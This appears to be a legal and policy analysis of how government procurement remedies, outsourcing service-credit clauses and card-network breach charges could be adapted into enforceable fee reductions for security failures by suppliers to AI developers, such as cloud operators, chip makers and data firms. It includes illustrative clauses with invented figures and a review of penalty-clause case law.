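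Companies that report their own failures can pay less. Aero Turbine, a defence contractor, and its private equity owner received credit for cooperating when they settled for $1.75 million, according to the Department of Justice's *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M*. The credit gives a contractor a reason to report a failure before an employee does. Self-reporting also counts in a contractor's favour under the Department of Energy's clause.

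### Criminal prosecution

Deliberate deception can also lead to criminal charges, including false statements, wire fraud and major fraud against the United States. Prosecutors must prove these charges beyond reasonable doubt, a much higher standard than in a civil case. Individuals can go to prison, so the threat of prosecution may influence managers who would never have to pay the company's damages.

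In December 2025 the Justice Department announced an indictment of a former senior manager at a government contractor. Prosecutors accused her of misleading federal customers and auditors about the security of a cloud platform, including whether it met FedRAMP requirements. A civil settlement does not protect a company from criminal charges. Honeywell's agreement expressly reserves the government's right to bring them, and to suspend or debar the company.

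Defrauding a private developer can also be a crime. The developer can report the fraud, but prosecutors decide whether to act, and a prosecution may take years to produce any compensation.

### What protects the contractor

The Contract Disputes Act lets contractors challenge most decisions about payment and termination. A contractor has 90 days to appeal to an independent board, or 12 months to sue in the Court of Federal Claims. Both examine the facts afresh, whereas the review of a Department of Energy fee cut is narrower. The contractor normally has to keep working during the dispute, so the government keeps its service.

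A contractor's main protection in False Claims Act cases is materiality, which requires the government to show that the broken requirement mattered to its decision to pay. The Supreme Court called this standard demanding in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). If an agency knew about a security weakness and kept paying in full, the contractor has strong evidence that the weakness was not material. According to National Law Review, it is unclear whether courts will treat cybersecurity terms as central enough to be material, and the answer will depend on the service and the data involved.

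The suspension of CMMC Phase 2 could help contractors argue that third-party certification was not material. It helps a contractor that reported a false score much less, because the self-assessments and the underlying security standard remain in force. Mondaq's *DoW Review Pauses Parts Of The CMMC Program* warns that inaccurate scores can still lead to liability.

Before debarring a company, an agency must give it notice and a chance to respond. If the parties genuinely dispute important facts, the company can usually present evidence and question witnesses, unless the case rests on a criminal conviction or civil judgment. The company can then ask a federal court to overturn an arbitrary decision. An agency can suspend a company before hearing its response, but only if there is adequate evidence and an immediate need to protect the government.

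### When these powers reach an AI supplier

These powers apply to a cloud operator, chip maker or data firm when it sells to a federal agency or works as a subcontractor on a federal project. An agency can terminate only its own contract, while debarment affects all of a firm's federal business. A subcontractor that never invoices the government can still be liable under the False Claims Act if its deception causes the prime contractor to submit a false invoice.

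Suppose a developer sells a model to the Defense Department and runs it on rented machines. The cloud operator tells the developer that the machines meet the required standard, knowing that they do not, and the developer bills the department. The operator could be liable for causing a false claim. The developer could also be liable if it ignored obvious warnings, as ILC's settlement over its cloud provider suggests. The government would receive the damages, which would be based on the government's loss rather than the value of the developer's weights.

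These powers do not apply to a purely private supply contract. If CoreWeave broke its security promises to OpenAI while hosting a commercial training run that involved no federal money, no agency could cut CoreWeave's pay under that contract, and OpenAI could not sue under the False Claims Act, even if CoreWeave also sold services to the government. But an agency could debar a supplier for defrauding a private customer, because the fraud casts doubt on whether the supplier is honest enough for federal work.

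Procurement rules therefore cover AI companies unevenly. Mitch and colleagues describe a possible extension of FedRAMP that would authorise AI developers for federal use and suspend those that did not meet its requirements. It would bind only developers that wanted federal business, and very strict requirements could lead some to forgo that business. The same limit would apply to their suppliers.

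| | Government buyer | AI developer with a private contract |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The contracting officer on payment and termination, senior officials on debarment and exclusion, and courts on false claims and crimes | The two companies by agreement, or else a judge or arbitrator |
| What the supplier can lose | Current payments, the rest of the contract, future federal work, and up to three times the government's loss plus penalties | Damages up to any cap, agreed credits, and the rest of the contract if its terms allow |
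| Proof of loss | Not needed for termination, debarment, exclusion or false-claim penalties, but needed for triple damages | Needed for damages, but not for agreed credits or termination |
| Reach beyond the contract | Other federal agencies, subcontractors and sometimes a company's new owner | Usually only the other party to the contract |
| Routes of appeal | A contract appeals board or the Court of Federal Claims for contract disputes, and other federal courts for debarment, exclusion and false claims | The court or arbitration body named in the contract, then any appeal the law allows |

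## How could a private supply contract tie fees to the severity of a breach?

A developer can't cut a supplier's fees on its own, but the two companies can agree that security failures will reduce them. The visible contracts between cloud operators and AI developers contain no such clause. The closest private examples are outsourcing contracts, which put part of the monthly fee at risk, and card network rules, which impose charges for data breaches. This section's illustrative clause draws on both, but its terms are invented.

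### Fees at risk in outsourcing contracts

San Diego County in California pays a company called Peraton to run its computer and telephone services. Under the County of San Diego's *Schedule 16.8 — Fee Reductions*, 10 per cent of Peraton's monthly fee is at risk. Each performance target has a weight, and the cost of missing one is:

fee cut = weight of the missed target × 10% × monthly fee

If the monthly fee is $100,000, the 10 per cent at risk is $10,000, and Peraton would lose 8 per cent of that, or $800, for missing a target with a weight of 8 per cent. The weights can add up to 200 per cent, but the total cut for a month cannot exceed the 10 per cent at risk. Skadden (2015), a law firm, explains that this lets the customer give more weight to the targets it cares about most, while the supplier still knows the most it can lose. San Diego can change the weights every three months with 30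 days' notice.

The cut is 50 per cent larger if Peraton misses the same target in two consecutive periods, and it doubles from the third. Peraton can earn back up to 75 per cent of some cuts. It recovers 25 per cent for each of the next three months in which it performs well above the missed target, such as reaching 95 per cent on a 90 per cent target. Separately, Peraton can invoice only 90 per cent of its monthly charges. The rest goes into a six-month fund, most or all of which depends on milestones that the county chooses in advance.

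Other public buyers use similar limits. A Texas state contract in Law Insider's *Common use of Service Level Credits Clause in Contracts* puts 10 per cent of the relevant invoice at risk, and a template from the Maryland Department of Information Technology caps credits at 10 per cent of monthly charges. A British contract in Contracts Finder's *Schedule 10 (Service Levels)* uses a sliding scale, so the supplier loses 5 per cent for each percentage point that availability falls below 99.9 per cent. A private company could copy any of these terms.

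One of San Diego County's rules for Peraton would be dangerous in a security clause. If Peraton handles only eight incidents in a month and misses its target on one, it scores 87.5 per cent, below the required 90. The county carries that result into the next month instead of cutting the fee, because otherwise a single mistake would count as failure. That is fair for routine support requests, but under a similar rule for stolen model weights, the supplier would avoid a fee cut after the first theft.

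### What card networks charge after a breach

After a breach like the one at Spec's, the card network charges the bank that connected the shop to it, and that bank usually passes the charge on. The network then distributes the money to the banks that issued the cards.

Chief Justice Sudderth, in *Visa Inc. v. Sally Beauty Holdings, Inc*, a Texas appeal, explained how Visa calculates its charge. The shop must have broken the card industry's security standard in a way that could have helped the hackers, and the expected cost must exceed a threshold. "Could have helped" is much easier to prove than the causation that a claim for damages requires. Visa then calculates:

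charge = extra fraud on the exposed accounts + (number of eligible accounts × about $2.50 to $7.00)

The formula excludes fraud above $3,000 on any one account. Visa also caps the charge at a percentage of the connecting bank's annual purchase volume and exempts some shops that have installed chip-card terminals.

Hackers broke into the beauty-supply chain Sally Beauty twice in just over a year. After the second attack, in 2015, Visa charged the chain's bank $14.29 million, and Sally Beauty paid the bank. A breach that began in 2014 at the restaurant company Landry's led to charges of more than $20 million against JPMorgan Chase and its payments subsidiary, according to the federal appeals judge Duncan (2023). Visa's share was $12.7 million and Mastercard's about $7.4 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Must Defend Landry's Inc. in $20 Million Data Breach Row*. The court held that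 Landry's contract required it to reimburse the bank, according to Justia's *Paymentech v. Landry's* (2023). First Data had failed to recover similar charges from Spec's under a contract with different wording.

Mastercard's *Account Data Compromise User Guide* (2017) gives an older but more detailed formula. For each exposed chip card without contactless technology, Mastercard charged $7.25 if a small bank had issued it and $3.75 if a very large one had. It then deducted 10 per cent because some cards would soon have expired. A breach that exposed a million such cards from very large banks would have cost about $3.4 million before any charge for fraud. For smaller shops, Mastercard could cap this charge at 5, 10 or 20 per cent of their Mastercard sales in the previous year. In the guide's example, a shop with $50,000 of sales would owe $2,500 instead of $39,000.

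The American Bankers Association's *Visa vs. Sally Beauty Supply* defends Visa's system as a fixed and capped way to settle costs that are "often immeasurable". The association represents banks, many of which receive these payments, but its argument applies even better to model weights, which are harder to value than card fraud. Visa's formula would be harder to apply to AI, because a card network can count exposed cards and multiply by a rate, whereas one stolen file may contain a developer's whole model. An AI contract would need to rank kinds of information by sensitivity, as the government does with classified documents.

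### Price, profit or a sum at risk

The Department of Energy takes its percentage cuts from its contractors' profit. A private clause could apply the same percentages to profit or to the whole price. In half a year, the operator in the invented contract charges $500 million and keeps $50 million as profit, so a cut to the price would be ten times as large as the same percentage cut to profit.

| Degree of failure | Share cut | Cut from profit | Cut from price |
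|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26 to 100% | $13 million to $50 million | $130 million to $500 million |
| Second | 11 to 26% | $5.5 million to $13 million | $55 million to $130 million |
| Third | Up to 11% | Up to $5.5 million | Up to $55 million |

Even the smallest first-degree price cut would cost the operator more than two and a half times its profit for the period. The operator would still have to pay for electricity, staff and loans, so it might spend less on security or fail during the developer's training run.

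Cutting the supplier's profit avoids that danger, but a private developer rarely knows how much profit its supplier makes on the contract. The Department of Energy sets its contractors' fees separately from their costs, but a cloud operator that charges a single price could make its profit look small by assigning more of its general costs to the developer's contract.

A third option is to put a fixed share of the price at risk, as San Diego does. In the invented contract, 10 per cent of a half-year's fees is $50 million, which happens to equal the operator's profit. The developer can calculate this sum from its own bills.

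Norton Rose Fulbright (2025), a law firm, says suppliers resist liability out of proportion to their revenue and profit margin, but if liability is too low, a supplier may find it easier to abandon a contract than perform it. Outsourcing contracts typically cap liability at 18 to 36 months of charges, according to Chambers' *Technology and Outsourcing 2025* (2025). For the invented contract, that cap would be $1.5 billion to $3 billion, so putting $50 million at risk would add little to the operator's largest possible loss.

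### Tiers and triggers

A fee clause can cover a serious risk of theft, a missing safeguard or late notice of an incident, as well as a proven theft. If it covered only proven thefts, it would seldom be used, because thefts are rare and may leave no trace. In each case the operator should lose money only if it broke a duty, as under the government's clause.

The illustrative scale below applies to a cloud operator with $50 million at risk in each half-year.

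| Tier | What the operator did | Share of the sum at risk | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Broke a security duty and so let someone copy model weights or decryption keys, or left them open to copying; or left out a critical safeguard | 60 to 100% | $30 million to $50 million |
| Serious | Broke a duty and so exposed training methods or customers' prompts; or installed a critical update late | 20 to 60% | $10 million to $30 million |
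| Minor | Broke any other security duty | Up to 20% | Up to $10 million |
| Concealment | Knowingly hid an incident or gave false information about it | A separate charge on top | $20 million |

The developer would list its most sensitive files and the critical safeguards in a schedule to the contract, so that the operator knew in advance what each failure could cost. Because a developer might want to put everything in the top tier, the contract could limit the number of entries, much as San Diego's 200 per cent limit forces the county to choose its priorities. The developer could update the list every quarter.

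The clause also has to state what counts as one failure. An operator that forgot to install one update on 10,000 machines made one mistake and should be charged only once. Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures* (2025) lets the network treat linked break-ins through a shared system as a single event. The illustrative clause would likewise cut the fee once for each cause, at the highest tier the failure reached. Total cuts in a half-year, excluding the charge for concealment, could not exceed $50 million.

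### How large the cut has to be

Suppose an operator with poor security could buy a precaution for $20 million per half-year that would lower its chance of a serious breach in that period from 6 per cent to 1 per cent. If it considered only the fee cut, it would buy the precaution when:

fall in the chance of a breach × chance that a breach leads to a cut × size of the cut > cost of the precaution

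If half of all breaches led to a fee cut, the cut would have to exceed $800 million (0.05 × 0.5 × cut > $20 million), which is more than the operator's whole bill for the half-year. Even a full refund to the developer after a breach therefore cannot make this precaution pay for itself.

A cut for the missing precaution itself can be much smaller. If an audit has an 80 per cent chance of finding that the precaution is missing, the condition becomes 0.8 × cut > $20 million, so any cut above $25 million is enough. The operator would lose at least $30 million under the top tier, which meets this condition. The Department of Energy's 26 per cent minimum would take only $13 million of the sum at risk, which is too little.

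The fee cut for a missing safeguard must exceed the safeguard's cost divided by the chance of discovery. If audits had only a 40 per cent chance of finding the gap, the cut would have to exceed $50 million, the whole sum at risk. Better audits can therefore replace larger cuts. The contract must allow these audits, and some should be unannounced. Otherwise the operator could wait until the week before an inspection to install the safeguard.

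The operator may also owe damages for a breach, which gives it a reason to take care beyond the fee cut. If the developer could recover the full $1 billion liability cap after half of all breaches, the precaution would save the operator $25 million in expected damages and would pay for itself without any fee cut. But if the contract excluded consequential loss and the developer could claim only $30 million of response costs, the saving would be $750,000. A fee cut for missing safeguards therefore adds the most incentive where the contract tightly limits damages.

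### Why reporting a breach must cost less than hiding it

An operator that discovers a break-in may be the only company that knows about it. If it thinks only about money, it will report the breach when:

cut after reporting < chance of discovery × total charge after concealment

Suppose a breach carries a $40 million fee cut, and the developer has a 40 per cent chance of learning about it if the operator doesn't report it. If the cut is the same whether or not the operator reports the breach, reporting costs the operator $40 million and hiding it costs $16 million on average. The $20 million charge for concealment raises the average cost of hiding to $24 million, so the operator still has a financial reason to stay silent. If the clause also halves the cut for prompt reporting, reporting costs $20 million and becomes cheaper than hiding.

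The discount weakens deterrence only slightly. Without it, the operator would hide the breach and expect to pay $24 million, compared with the $20 million it pays with the discount. The discount also means the developer learns of the theft early enough to change its keys, warn its own customers or ask a court to stop a rival from using the weights.

The discount for confessing should not apply to a safeguard that the operator chose to leave out. Otherwise, an operator could save $20 million by leaving it out, confess just before an audit, and lose only $15 million.

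The charge for concealment also has to be exempt from the limit on fee cuts. The Department of Energy's clause has no such exemption, so a contractor that already expects to lose its whole fee would forfeit nothing more by staying silent, although it may still face fines or prosecution.

Card networks charge for late reports too. Visa's *What To Do If Compromised* (2026) requires companies to report a suspected breach within three days. It sets charges for late or false reports, starting at $5,000 for the smallest shops and rising to a maximum of $100,000 per incident. The maximum is less than 1 per cent of Sally Beauty's $14.29 million. If $100,000 were the only extra cost of hiding a breach of that size, reporting it would be cheaper than hiding it only if the chance of discovery were above 99 per cent. Visa can still expect to discover many breaches because fraud on the stolen cards exposes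 them, but a developer whose model weights are stolen may see no such sign.

Mastercard can charge a bank up to $25,000 for each day that the bank fails to follow Mastercard's breach procedures, or about $9.1 million over a year. The bank's 24-hour reporting deadline starts when it knew of the breach or should have known with reasonable security practices. CoreWeave's reporting deadlines for OpenAI and Meta start only when CoreWeave actually knows of a breach, so a developer could borrow Mastercard's wording to make a supplier pay for slow detection.

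### Who decides how serious it was

The company that chooses the severity tier controls a lot of money. CoreWeave's public terms let CoreWeave settle disputes itself, in good faith and from its own logs, which the customer can ask to audit. Mastercard also decides its own cases. A bank has 30 days to appeal and pays $5,000 for the review, and Mastercard's decision is final. A cloud operator would be unlikely to let a developer choose the tier with $50 million at stake, and the developer would have good reason not to let the operator choose it.

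In the illustrative clause, an independent investigator would establish the facts and a jointly chosen expert would select the tier. Visa bars forensic investigators who have worked for the breached company in the previous three years, and requires those who do investigate to send their findings directly to Visa. A developer could ask for both rules. Visa can also charge larger companies $10,000 a month if a required investigation is unfinished after four full months, which discourages them from delaying.

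If a bank fails to cooperate without good cause, Mastercard can, after giving the bank a chance to explain, assume that the withheld information would have counted against the bank. Under a similar term in a supply contract, an operator that deleted its access logs could not use their absence to argue for a lower tier.

The expert would also consider mitigating factors. Mastercard looks at whether the shop met the security standard, reported promptly, cooperated and could reasonably have prevented the breach, and it can waive the whole charge. It also offers some fixed discounts. For example, if a US shop meets conditions such as having had no other breach in the past year, Mastercard halves its card-replacement charge if the shop took at least 75 per cent of its payments through chip terminals, and waives the charge at 95 per cent. A shop can therefore estimate the savings from better terminals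 before buying them. An AI contract could offer a fixed discount to an operator whose staff cannot access the keys that encrypt the weights.

For a breach, the expert would calculate:

fee cut = sum at risk × share for the tier × (1 − discount) × operator's share of the fault

Suppose the expert sets the share at 80 per cent, the operator earns the 50 per cent discount for prompt reporting, and the developer's carelessness accounts for a quarter of the fault. The cut would be $50 million × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75, or $15 million.

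### Collecting the money and keeping other remedies

The developer needs a way to take the fee reduction without breaching a ban on withholding payment, such as the one in CoreWeave's agreements. The British contract defines service credits as a reduction in the amount payable, so the customer owes less and isn't withholding payment. San Diego's six-month fund goes further by keeping the money from the supplier until the period ends.

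A credit that applies only to future use of the service, as under CoreWeave's public terms, also loses its value if the customer leaves. Peraton must pay San Diego any unused reductions when their contract ends. A similar term would suit a developer that terminates because of the breach.

Many thefts come to light after the period in which they happened, so the illustrative clause would let the developer recover fees for two years afterwards. The operator would want a right to get its money back if the expert's decision turned out to be wrong. Similarly, Mastercard can reclaim payments from the banks it compensated until it has resolved every legal claim over the breach.

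Earn-back needs strict limits. Slaw's *Service Level Earn Backs in Outsourcing* warns that a customer who grants it late in negotiations can undermine the system of credits. If an operator could recover 75 per cent of the $30 million fee cut for a missing safeguard, it would risk only $7.5 million, so the $20 million precaution would no longer be worth buying. Several months of good service also cannot undo the theft of model weights. Earn-back is better suited to the minor tier, where it gives the operator a reason to fix small faults quickly.

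The contract must also state whether the developer can still claim damages after receiving a credit. A Texas state contract quoted by Law Insider favors the customer on this point. Under it, credits are not the only remedy and do not count toward the supplier's liability cap, but the supplier can deduct them from any damages the customer later wins for the same failure.

The total the developer receives can depend on whether that deduction is made before or after the liability cap applies. Suppose a developer has already received a $40 million fee cut and then proves a $5 billion loss under a contract with a $1 billion cap. If the operator deducts the $40 million from the capped award, the developer receives $1 billion in total, including the fee cut. If the operator deducts it from the loss before applying the cap, the remaining $4.96 billion still exceeds the cap, so the developer receives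 $1.04 billion in total.

### Higher prices, disputes and shared fault

Suppliers would probably raise their prices to cover the risk, by an amount that depends on how careful they are. The operator that buys the $20 million precaution has a 1 per cent chance of a breach, and half of breaches lead to a fee cut of at most $50 million, so it expects to lose no more than $250,000 per half-year. If it passed on both the price of the precaution and this expected loss, the developer would pay about $20.3 million more, or 4 per cent of its bill. The developer's expected loss from theft would fall by $250 million if each serious breach cost it $5 billion.

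An operator that already had the precaution would need to add much less to its price, so the lower price would also give the developer some evidence about its security. But a cautious company might charge well above the average loss, because a single decision could cost it half a year's profit. It would also add something for the risk that an auditor makes a mistake.

Large sums give both sides a reason to dispute which tier a breach belongs in, but a scale whose tiers meet at their boundaries can reduce the amount at stake. In the illustrative scale, the serious tier ends at $30 million and the severe tier begins there, so moving a borderline case from one to the other need not change the fee cut. If the clause had three fixed cuts of $10 million, $30 million and $50 million, the choice of tier in every borderline case would change the cut by $20 million.

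If the developer caused the breach, for example because one of its engineers gave away a password, and the operator broke no duty, the fee should not be cut. If both companies made mistakes, the expert can divide the fault between them, as OpenAI's indemnity from CoreWeave does. The developer's carelessness should not affect a cut for a missing safeguard, because the operator promised to install the safeguard regardless.

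A developer that profits from every fault it finds might use audits to reduce its bill rather than to improve security. The contract could make false accusations less profitable by requiring the developer to spend any fee reduction on extra protection for its own systems. The operator would still lose the same amount in fees, but the developer would have less money to cover other losses from the breach.

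An operator may also concentrate on the listed safeguards and neglect everything else. To reduce that risk, the minor tier covers breaches of other duties, but its fee cuts are small and an auditor may not look for faults outside the list. Regular updates to the list would help if the developer knew which new threats mattered.

### Different scales for different suppliers

Chip makers and training-data firms hold different information and are paid in different ways, so the cloud operator's scale would fit them badly. The table gives possible terms for each.

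| | Cloud operator | Chip or server maker | Training-data firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum at risk | 10% of six months' fees | 5% of the purchase price, kept back for two years | 10% of six months' billings |
| Severe | Let someone copy weights or keys, or left out a critical safeguard | Hid a flaw that it knew attackers were using | Gave one customer's training methods to another, or let an outsider copy them |
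| Serious | Exposed customers' prompts, or installed a critical update late | Provided the fix for a critical flaw after the agreed deadline | Exposed workers' identity documents |
| Minor | Skipped a routine check of its access logs | Gave an incomplete list of software components | Kept old project files past their deletion date |
| Main evidence | Audits and access logs | Dates of flaw reports and fixes | Access logs and records of who holds each project's files |

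A chip or server maker usually receives a single payment, so the buyer has to withhold part of it. Withholding 5 per cent on the $200 million of servers in the earlier example would hold back $10 million. The cloud operator would normally hold this money, because it buys the machines. A developer could use a flow-down clause to require the operator to include such terms in its purchase contracts.

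The maker's tiers should not penalize it merely for finding a flaw in its own product, since that would give it a reason to stop looking or stay silent. In the table, it loses money for hiding the flaw or fixing it late. Those failures are also easier to prove, because there is usually a record of when the maker learned of a flaw and when it released the fix.

A training-data firm keeps less than half of what it bills. For the hypothetical customer that spent $10 million a month with Mercor, $6 million in fees would be at risk over six months. That is between a quarter and a third of the $18 million to $24 million that Mercor would keep after paying its contractors. The clause should forbid the firm from recovering the fee reduction from its workers' pay, since the workers may be victims of the same breach.

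One break-in at such a firm could also lead all of its customers to cut the fees they pay at the same time. If every customer used the same terms, the combined cuts could not exceed 10 per cent of the firm's billings for the period, apart from any charge for concealment. A firm could plan for a loss of that size more easily than for several damages claims, because the size of each claim depends on what that customer's secrets were worth.

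## Would a court enforce such a fee reduction?

An operator that lost $50 million under the illustrative clause would probably argue that the fee cut was a penalty. If a court agreed, the clause would normally be void, and the developer would have to prove its loss and claim damages subject to the contract's exclusions and cap. American and English courts both refuse to enforce penalties, but they compare the agreed sum with different things.

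### How the tests differ

Section 356 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts lets the parties fix damages in advance, but only at an amount "reasonable in the light of the anticipated or actual loss" and the difficulty of proving that loss. The harder the loss is to prove, the more latitude the parties have in setting the amount. This favours a developer, because stolen weights have no market price, so the loss is hard to prove. The Restatement is not a statute, but many state courts follow it.

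For goods, section 2-718 of the Uniform Commercial Code sets almost the same test, with the added factor of the "inconvenience or nonfeasibility of otherwise obtaining an adequate remedy". The section would apply to money that a buyer holds back from a server maker, but usually not to a cloud contract.

California law presumes that such a clause between businesses is valid. To invalidate it under section 1671(b) of the Civil Code, the supplier must show that the clause was "unreasonable under the circumstances existing at the time the contract was made", so the amount the developer eventually lost doesn't matter.

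New York law governs both CoreWeave agreements. In *Truck Rent-A-Center v. Puritan Farms 2nd* (1977), the state's highest court said it would enforce a sum that bears "a reasonable proportion to the probable loss" if the actual loss is hard to estimate. The party challenging the clause must prove that it is a penalty. A court may find a penalty even when the parties were well advised. In *Trustees of Columbia University v. D'Agostino Supermarkets* (2020), a landlord had let a supermarket chain leave its lease early for about $260,000 in instalments, with roughly $1 million due if the chain defaulted on them. The court refused to enforce the larger sum.

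The UK Supreme Court changed English law in *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015). A clause is now a penalty if the burden it imposes for a breach is "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" the other party has in performance. That interest can go beyond compensation, and a clause may aim to deter a breach but not simply to punish it. The court also called the older concepts of deterrence and a genuine pre-estimate of loss "unhelpful".

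| Law | What the court compares the sum with | When it judges |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement, section 356 | Expected or actual loss, with latitude if loss is hard to prove | At signing or after the breach |
| Uniform Commercial Code, section 2-718 | The same, plus the difficulty of getting another adequate remedy | At signing or after the breach |
| California, section 1671(b) | The losses the parties could have expected | At signing |
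| New York | Probable loss, if actual loss is hard to estimate | Mainly at signing |
| England | Any legitimate interest in performance | At signing |

These differences would hardly matter after a theft of model weights, because $50 million is 1 per cent of the hypothetical developer's $5 billion loss. They matter much more if nobody stole anything but the operator left out a safeguard or reported an incident late.

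### Is the cut a price or a punishment?

The developer could avoid the penalty rule if the court accepted that the clause sets a price. Suppose the developer agrees to pay $450 million for half a year of computing, and another $50 million if the operator passes its security audits. An operator that fails an audit has not earned the extra $50 million. The rule applies to remedies for breach, and courts do not generally use it to review whether a price is fair.

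*Cavendish* supports this argument. Talal El Makdessi and a partner sold control of a large Middle Eastern advertising group for up to $147.5 million, payable in stages. A seller who broke a promise not to compete with the business would lose the later payments. Makdessi broke his promise and stood to lose up to $44 million, although the company settled its own claim against him for $500,000. The UK Supreme Court enforced the term as a price adjustment. The group was worth less to the buyer if the buyer could not trust the sellers, and the judges had no reliable way to calculate how much less. A developer could likewise argue that an operator's services are worth less, by an amount that is hard to calculate, once it no longer trusts the operator with its weights.

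The judgment also approves an earlier decision that let a lender charge more interest after a default, because a borrower in default is a greater credit risk. Similarly, a data centre that lacks a promised safeguard provides a riskier service, which justifies a lower price.

New York's highest court enforced a comparable reduction in *Bates Advertising USA v. 498 Seventh* (2006). It upheld a lease term that reduced a tenant's rent because the landlord had not finished promised building work on time.

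The operator would reply that courts look at what a clause does rather than what the parties call it. The Restatement's official comment warns that parties may disguise a penalty as a discount or a choice between two ways of performing. In *Ridgley v. Topa Thrift & Loan* (1998), a lender agreed to waive a charge for early repayment if the borrower made every payment on time. The California Supreme Court treated the charge as a penalty for late payment and refused to enforce it. The English judges likewise said that a disguised punishment is still a penalty even if the contract includes it in the price formula.

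A judge might therefore ask whether the developer would ever have bought the cheaper service. If no developer would keep frontier weights on unencrypted machines at any price, a listed price for unencrypted machines looks fictitious. A lower price for slower security updates is more believable.

The governing law also affects whether the price argument works. All the judges in *Cavendish* refused to extend the penalty rule to clauses that a breach does not trigger, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Unshackles the Rule on Penalties*. Australia's High Court had already extended the rule to some such clauses in 2012.

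### Genesco's challenge to Visa

The shoe and hat retailer Genesco used the penalty argument to challenge charges for a data breach. Attackers had software on its payment network from December 2009 to December 2010. Visa then charged Genesco's two banks $13,298,900.16, and the banks collected the money from Genesco. Genesco had no claim of its own under Visa's contracts with the banks, so it sued Visa in March 2013 using the banks' rights.

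Visa described only $10,000 of the total as fines for failing to ensure that Genesco met the card industry's security standard. It presented the rest as reimbursement for the banks that had issued the cards, according to the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *Genesco, Inc. v. Visa U.S.A., Inc* (2014). Genesco argued that the charges lacked a factual basis and were penalties under California law. It also claimed that Visa's internal documents showed that Visa intended to punish, according to Mondaq's *Genesco Testing Legality of Visa's Fine for Lack of PCI Compliance*.

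In July 2013 the court refused to dismiss Genesco's claims for unfair competition and unjust enrichment. It held that the charges might be an unenforceable penalty because they might bear no relationship to actual losses (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Genesco Wins One, Loses One*, 2013). At that stage the court was deciding only whether Genesco's allegations could support a claim.

In its unfair-competition ruling, the court also relied on the public effect of Visa's charges, which it said "implicate fairness in the credit and debit card markets" (quoted in ZwillGen's *Allegations That PCI Fines Violate Public Policy Survive Summary Judgement*). An operator would find it harder to make that argument about one negotiated cloud contract.

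Genesco then asked the court to rule in its favour without a trial. In November 2013 the judge declined in a one-line order, but allowed Genesco to ask again once the parties had exchanged more evidence. The companies settled in May 2016. Genesco recorded a pretax gain of $9 million from the settlement, about two-thirds of the $13.3 million it had sought to recover.

The settlement left the penalty question undecided. A supplier can cite the July 2013 ruling to show that the penalty argument is credible, but not that it would succeed. The case also suggests that a developer facing such a challenge could spend three years in court and then give back much of the money.

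### Three versions of the clause

A court is most likely to enforce a clause that sets tiers of fee reductions based on estimated loss. In the earlier example, leaving out the $20 million precaution raised the chance of a serious breach from 1 to 6 per cent. If such a breach would cost $5 billion, the missing precaution adds $250 million to the developer's expected loss. A fee cut of $30 million to $50 million is at most a fifth of that.

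The expert should set the cut more carefully for small faults. If skipping one check of the access logs adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a theft, the expected loss is $500,000. The minor tier's maximum cut of $10 million would be 20 times that, so the expert should choose a much smaller one.

Even the larger fee cut could fail under the Restatement if no theft followed. In one of its illustrations, a builder promises to pay $1,000 for each day it is late in finishing a racetrack grandstand. The promise is normally enforceable, but not if the owner had no permission to open the track during the delay and so lost nothing. An operator could argue that a missing safeguard is equally harmless if no attacker exploited the gap. The developer could reply that it bore a risk and paid for protection it never received. In California, the developer could add that the court should consider only what the parties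 knew at signing.

A flat 100 per cent cut for any incident is much harder to defend. In the invented contract, it would cost the operator the whole half-year's price of $500 million, even if an employee lost a laptop containing one invoice. Under English guidance from 1915, a court presumes that a clause is a penalty if it charges the same sum for serious and trivial breaches. In *Gilbert-Ash v. Modern Engineering* (1974), most of the judges accepted counsel's concession that a term letting a contractor withhold every payment after any breach was a penalty.

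The presumption can be rebutted. In *Dunlop v. New Garage* (1915), the House of Lords enforced a charge of £5 for every tyre sold in breach of a distribution agreement, because each sale threatened the manufacturer's whole pricing system. A developer could argue that any security incident similarly destroys its trust in the operator, but a lost invoice is little evidence of whether the operator can protect model weights.

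The clause's overreach could cost the developer most after a real theft. A $500 million fee cut would cover only a tenth of the developer's $5 billion loss, but if a court struck down the clause, the developer would be left with ordinary damages, which might be $30 million if the contract excluded consequential loss. Some US courts would judge the clause by the breach that actually happened and might enforce it, but a developer could not count on that.

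The English penalty rule applies only to terms triggered by a breach of contract, so it might not apply to a term that cut the fee after any incident, whether or not the operator had broken a duty. The court would still examine the substance of the term. Few operators would accept such a term, because they could lose all their revenue after an attack that no reasonable precaution would have stopped.

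If the operator gives late notice, the third version reduces its fee without proof that the developer lost anything. Suppose an operator reports a break-in three days late and owes $20 million, but investigators find that the intruder took nothing. American law could be a serious obstacle to enforcing that charge. In *Priebe & Sons v. United States* (1947), the Supreme Court refused to enforce a charge against a supplier of dried eggs that was late in having them inspected. The eggs were ready by the time the government wanted them, so the delay had caused no loss.

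English law is more favourable to enforcement. In the parking case decided together with *Cavendish*, a motorist overstayed a two-hour limit by nearly an hour. The court enforced the £85 charge because the car park company had a legitimate interest in making spaces available to other drivers. A developer's interest in early warning is just as easy to explain, since a warning could let the developer cancel stolen keys before a thief used them.

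A daily charge would be safer than a single sum under either system. At $1 million a day, the three-day delay would cost the operator $3 million. If each day of silence gave an intruder a 1 in 1,000 chance of copying the weights, the developer's expected loss would be $5 million a day. The $20 million charge for concealment in the illustrative clause is easier to justify because it applies only to deliberate deception.

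### How drafting can help

The developer should explain in the contract what the clause protects. In *Cavendish*, the sellers acknowledged in writing that goodwill mattered and that the price reflected it, and the judges relied on that background. A cloud contract could likewise state that a theft of weights would cause losses that are hard to calculate, and that early notice can reduce those losses. The developer should also keep the calculations behind each tier, because an American court would have little to compare with the agreed sum if it had only the contract's explanation.

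Graduated tiers help to show that the fee reduction is proportionate to the seriousness of the breach, but only if the amounts are reasonable for the least serious breach in each tier as well as the most serious. For example, a minimum reduction of $30 million for every severe failure must be reasonable even for the least harmful failure in that tier.

An independent assessor can reduce disputes about the facts, but cannot make an excessive fee reduction enforceable. Genesco's case shows the difficulty of letting the company that imposes a charge also decide whether it is due. According to the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee, an outside investigator found that Genesco had broken three security requirements, but a Visa employee who reviewed the report disagreed about one of them. Visa later approved the case for its recovery programmes based on summaries prepared by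 its own staff.

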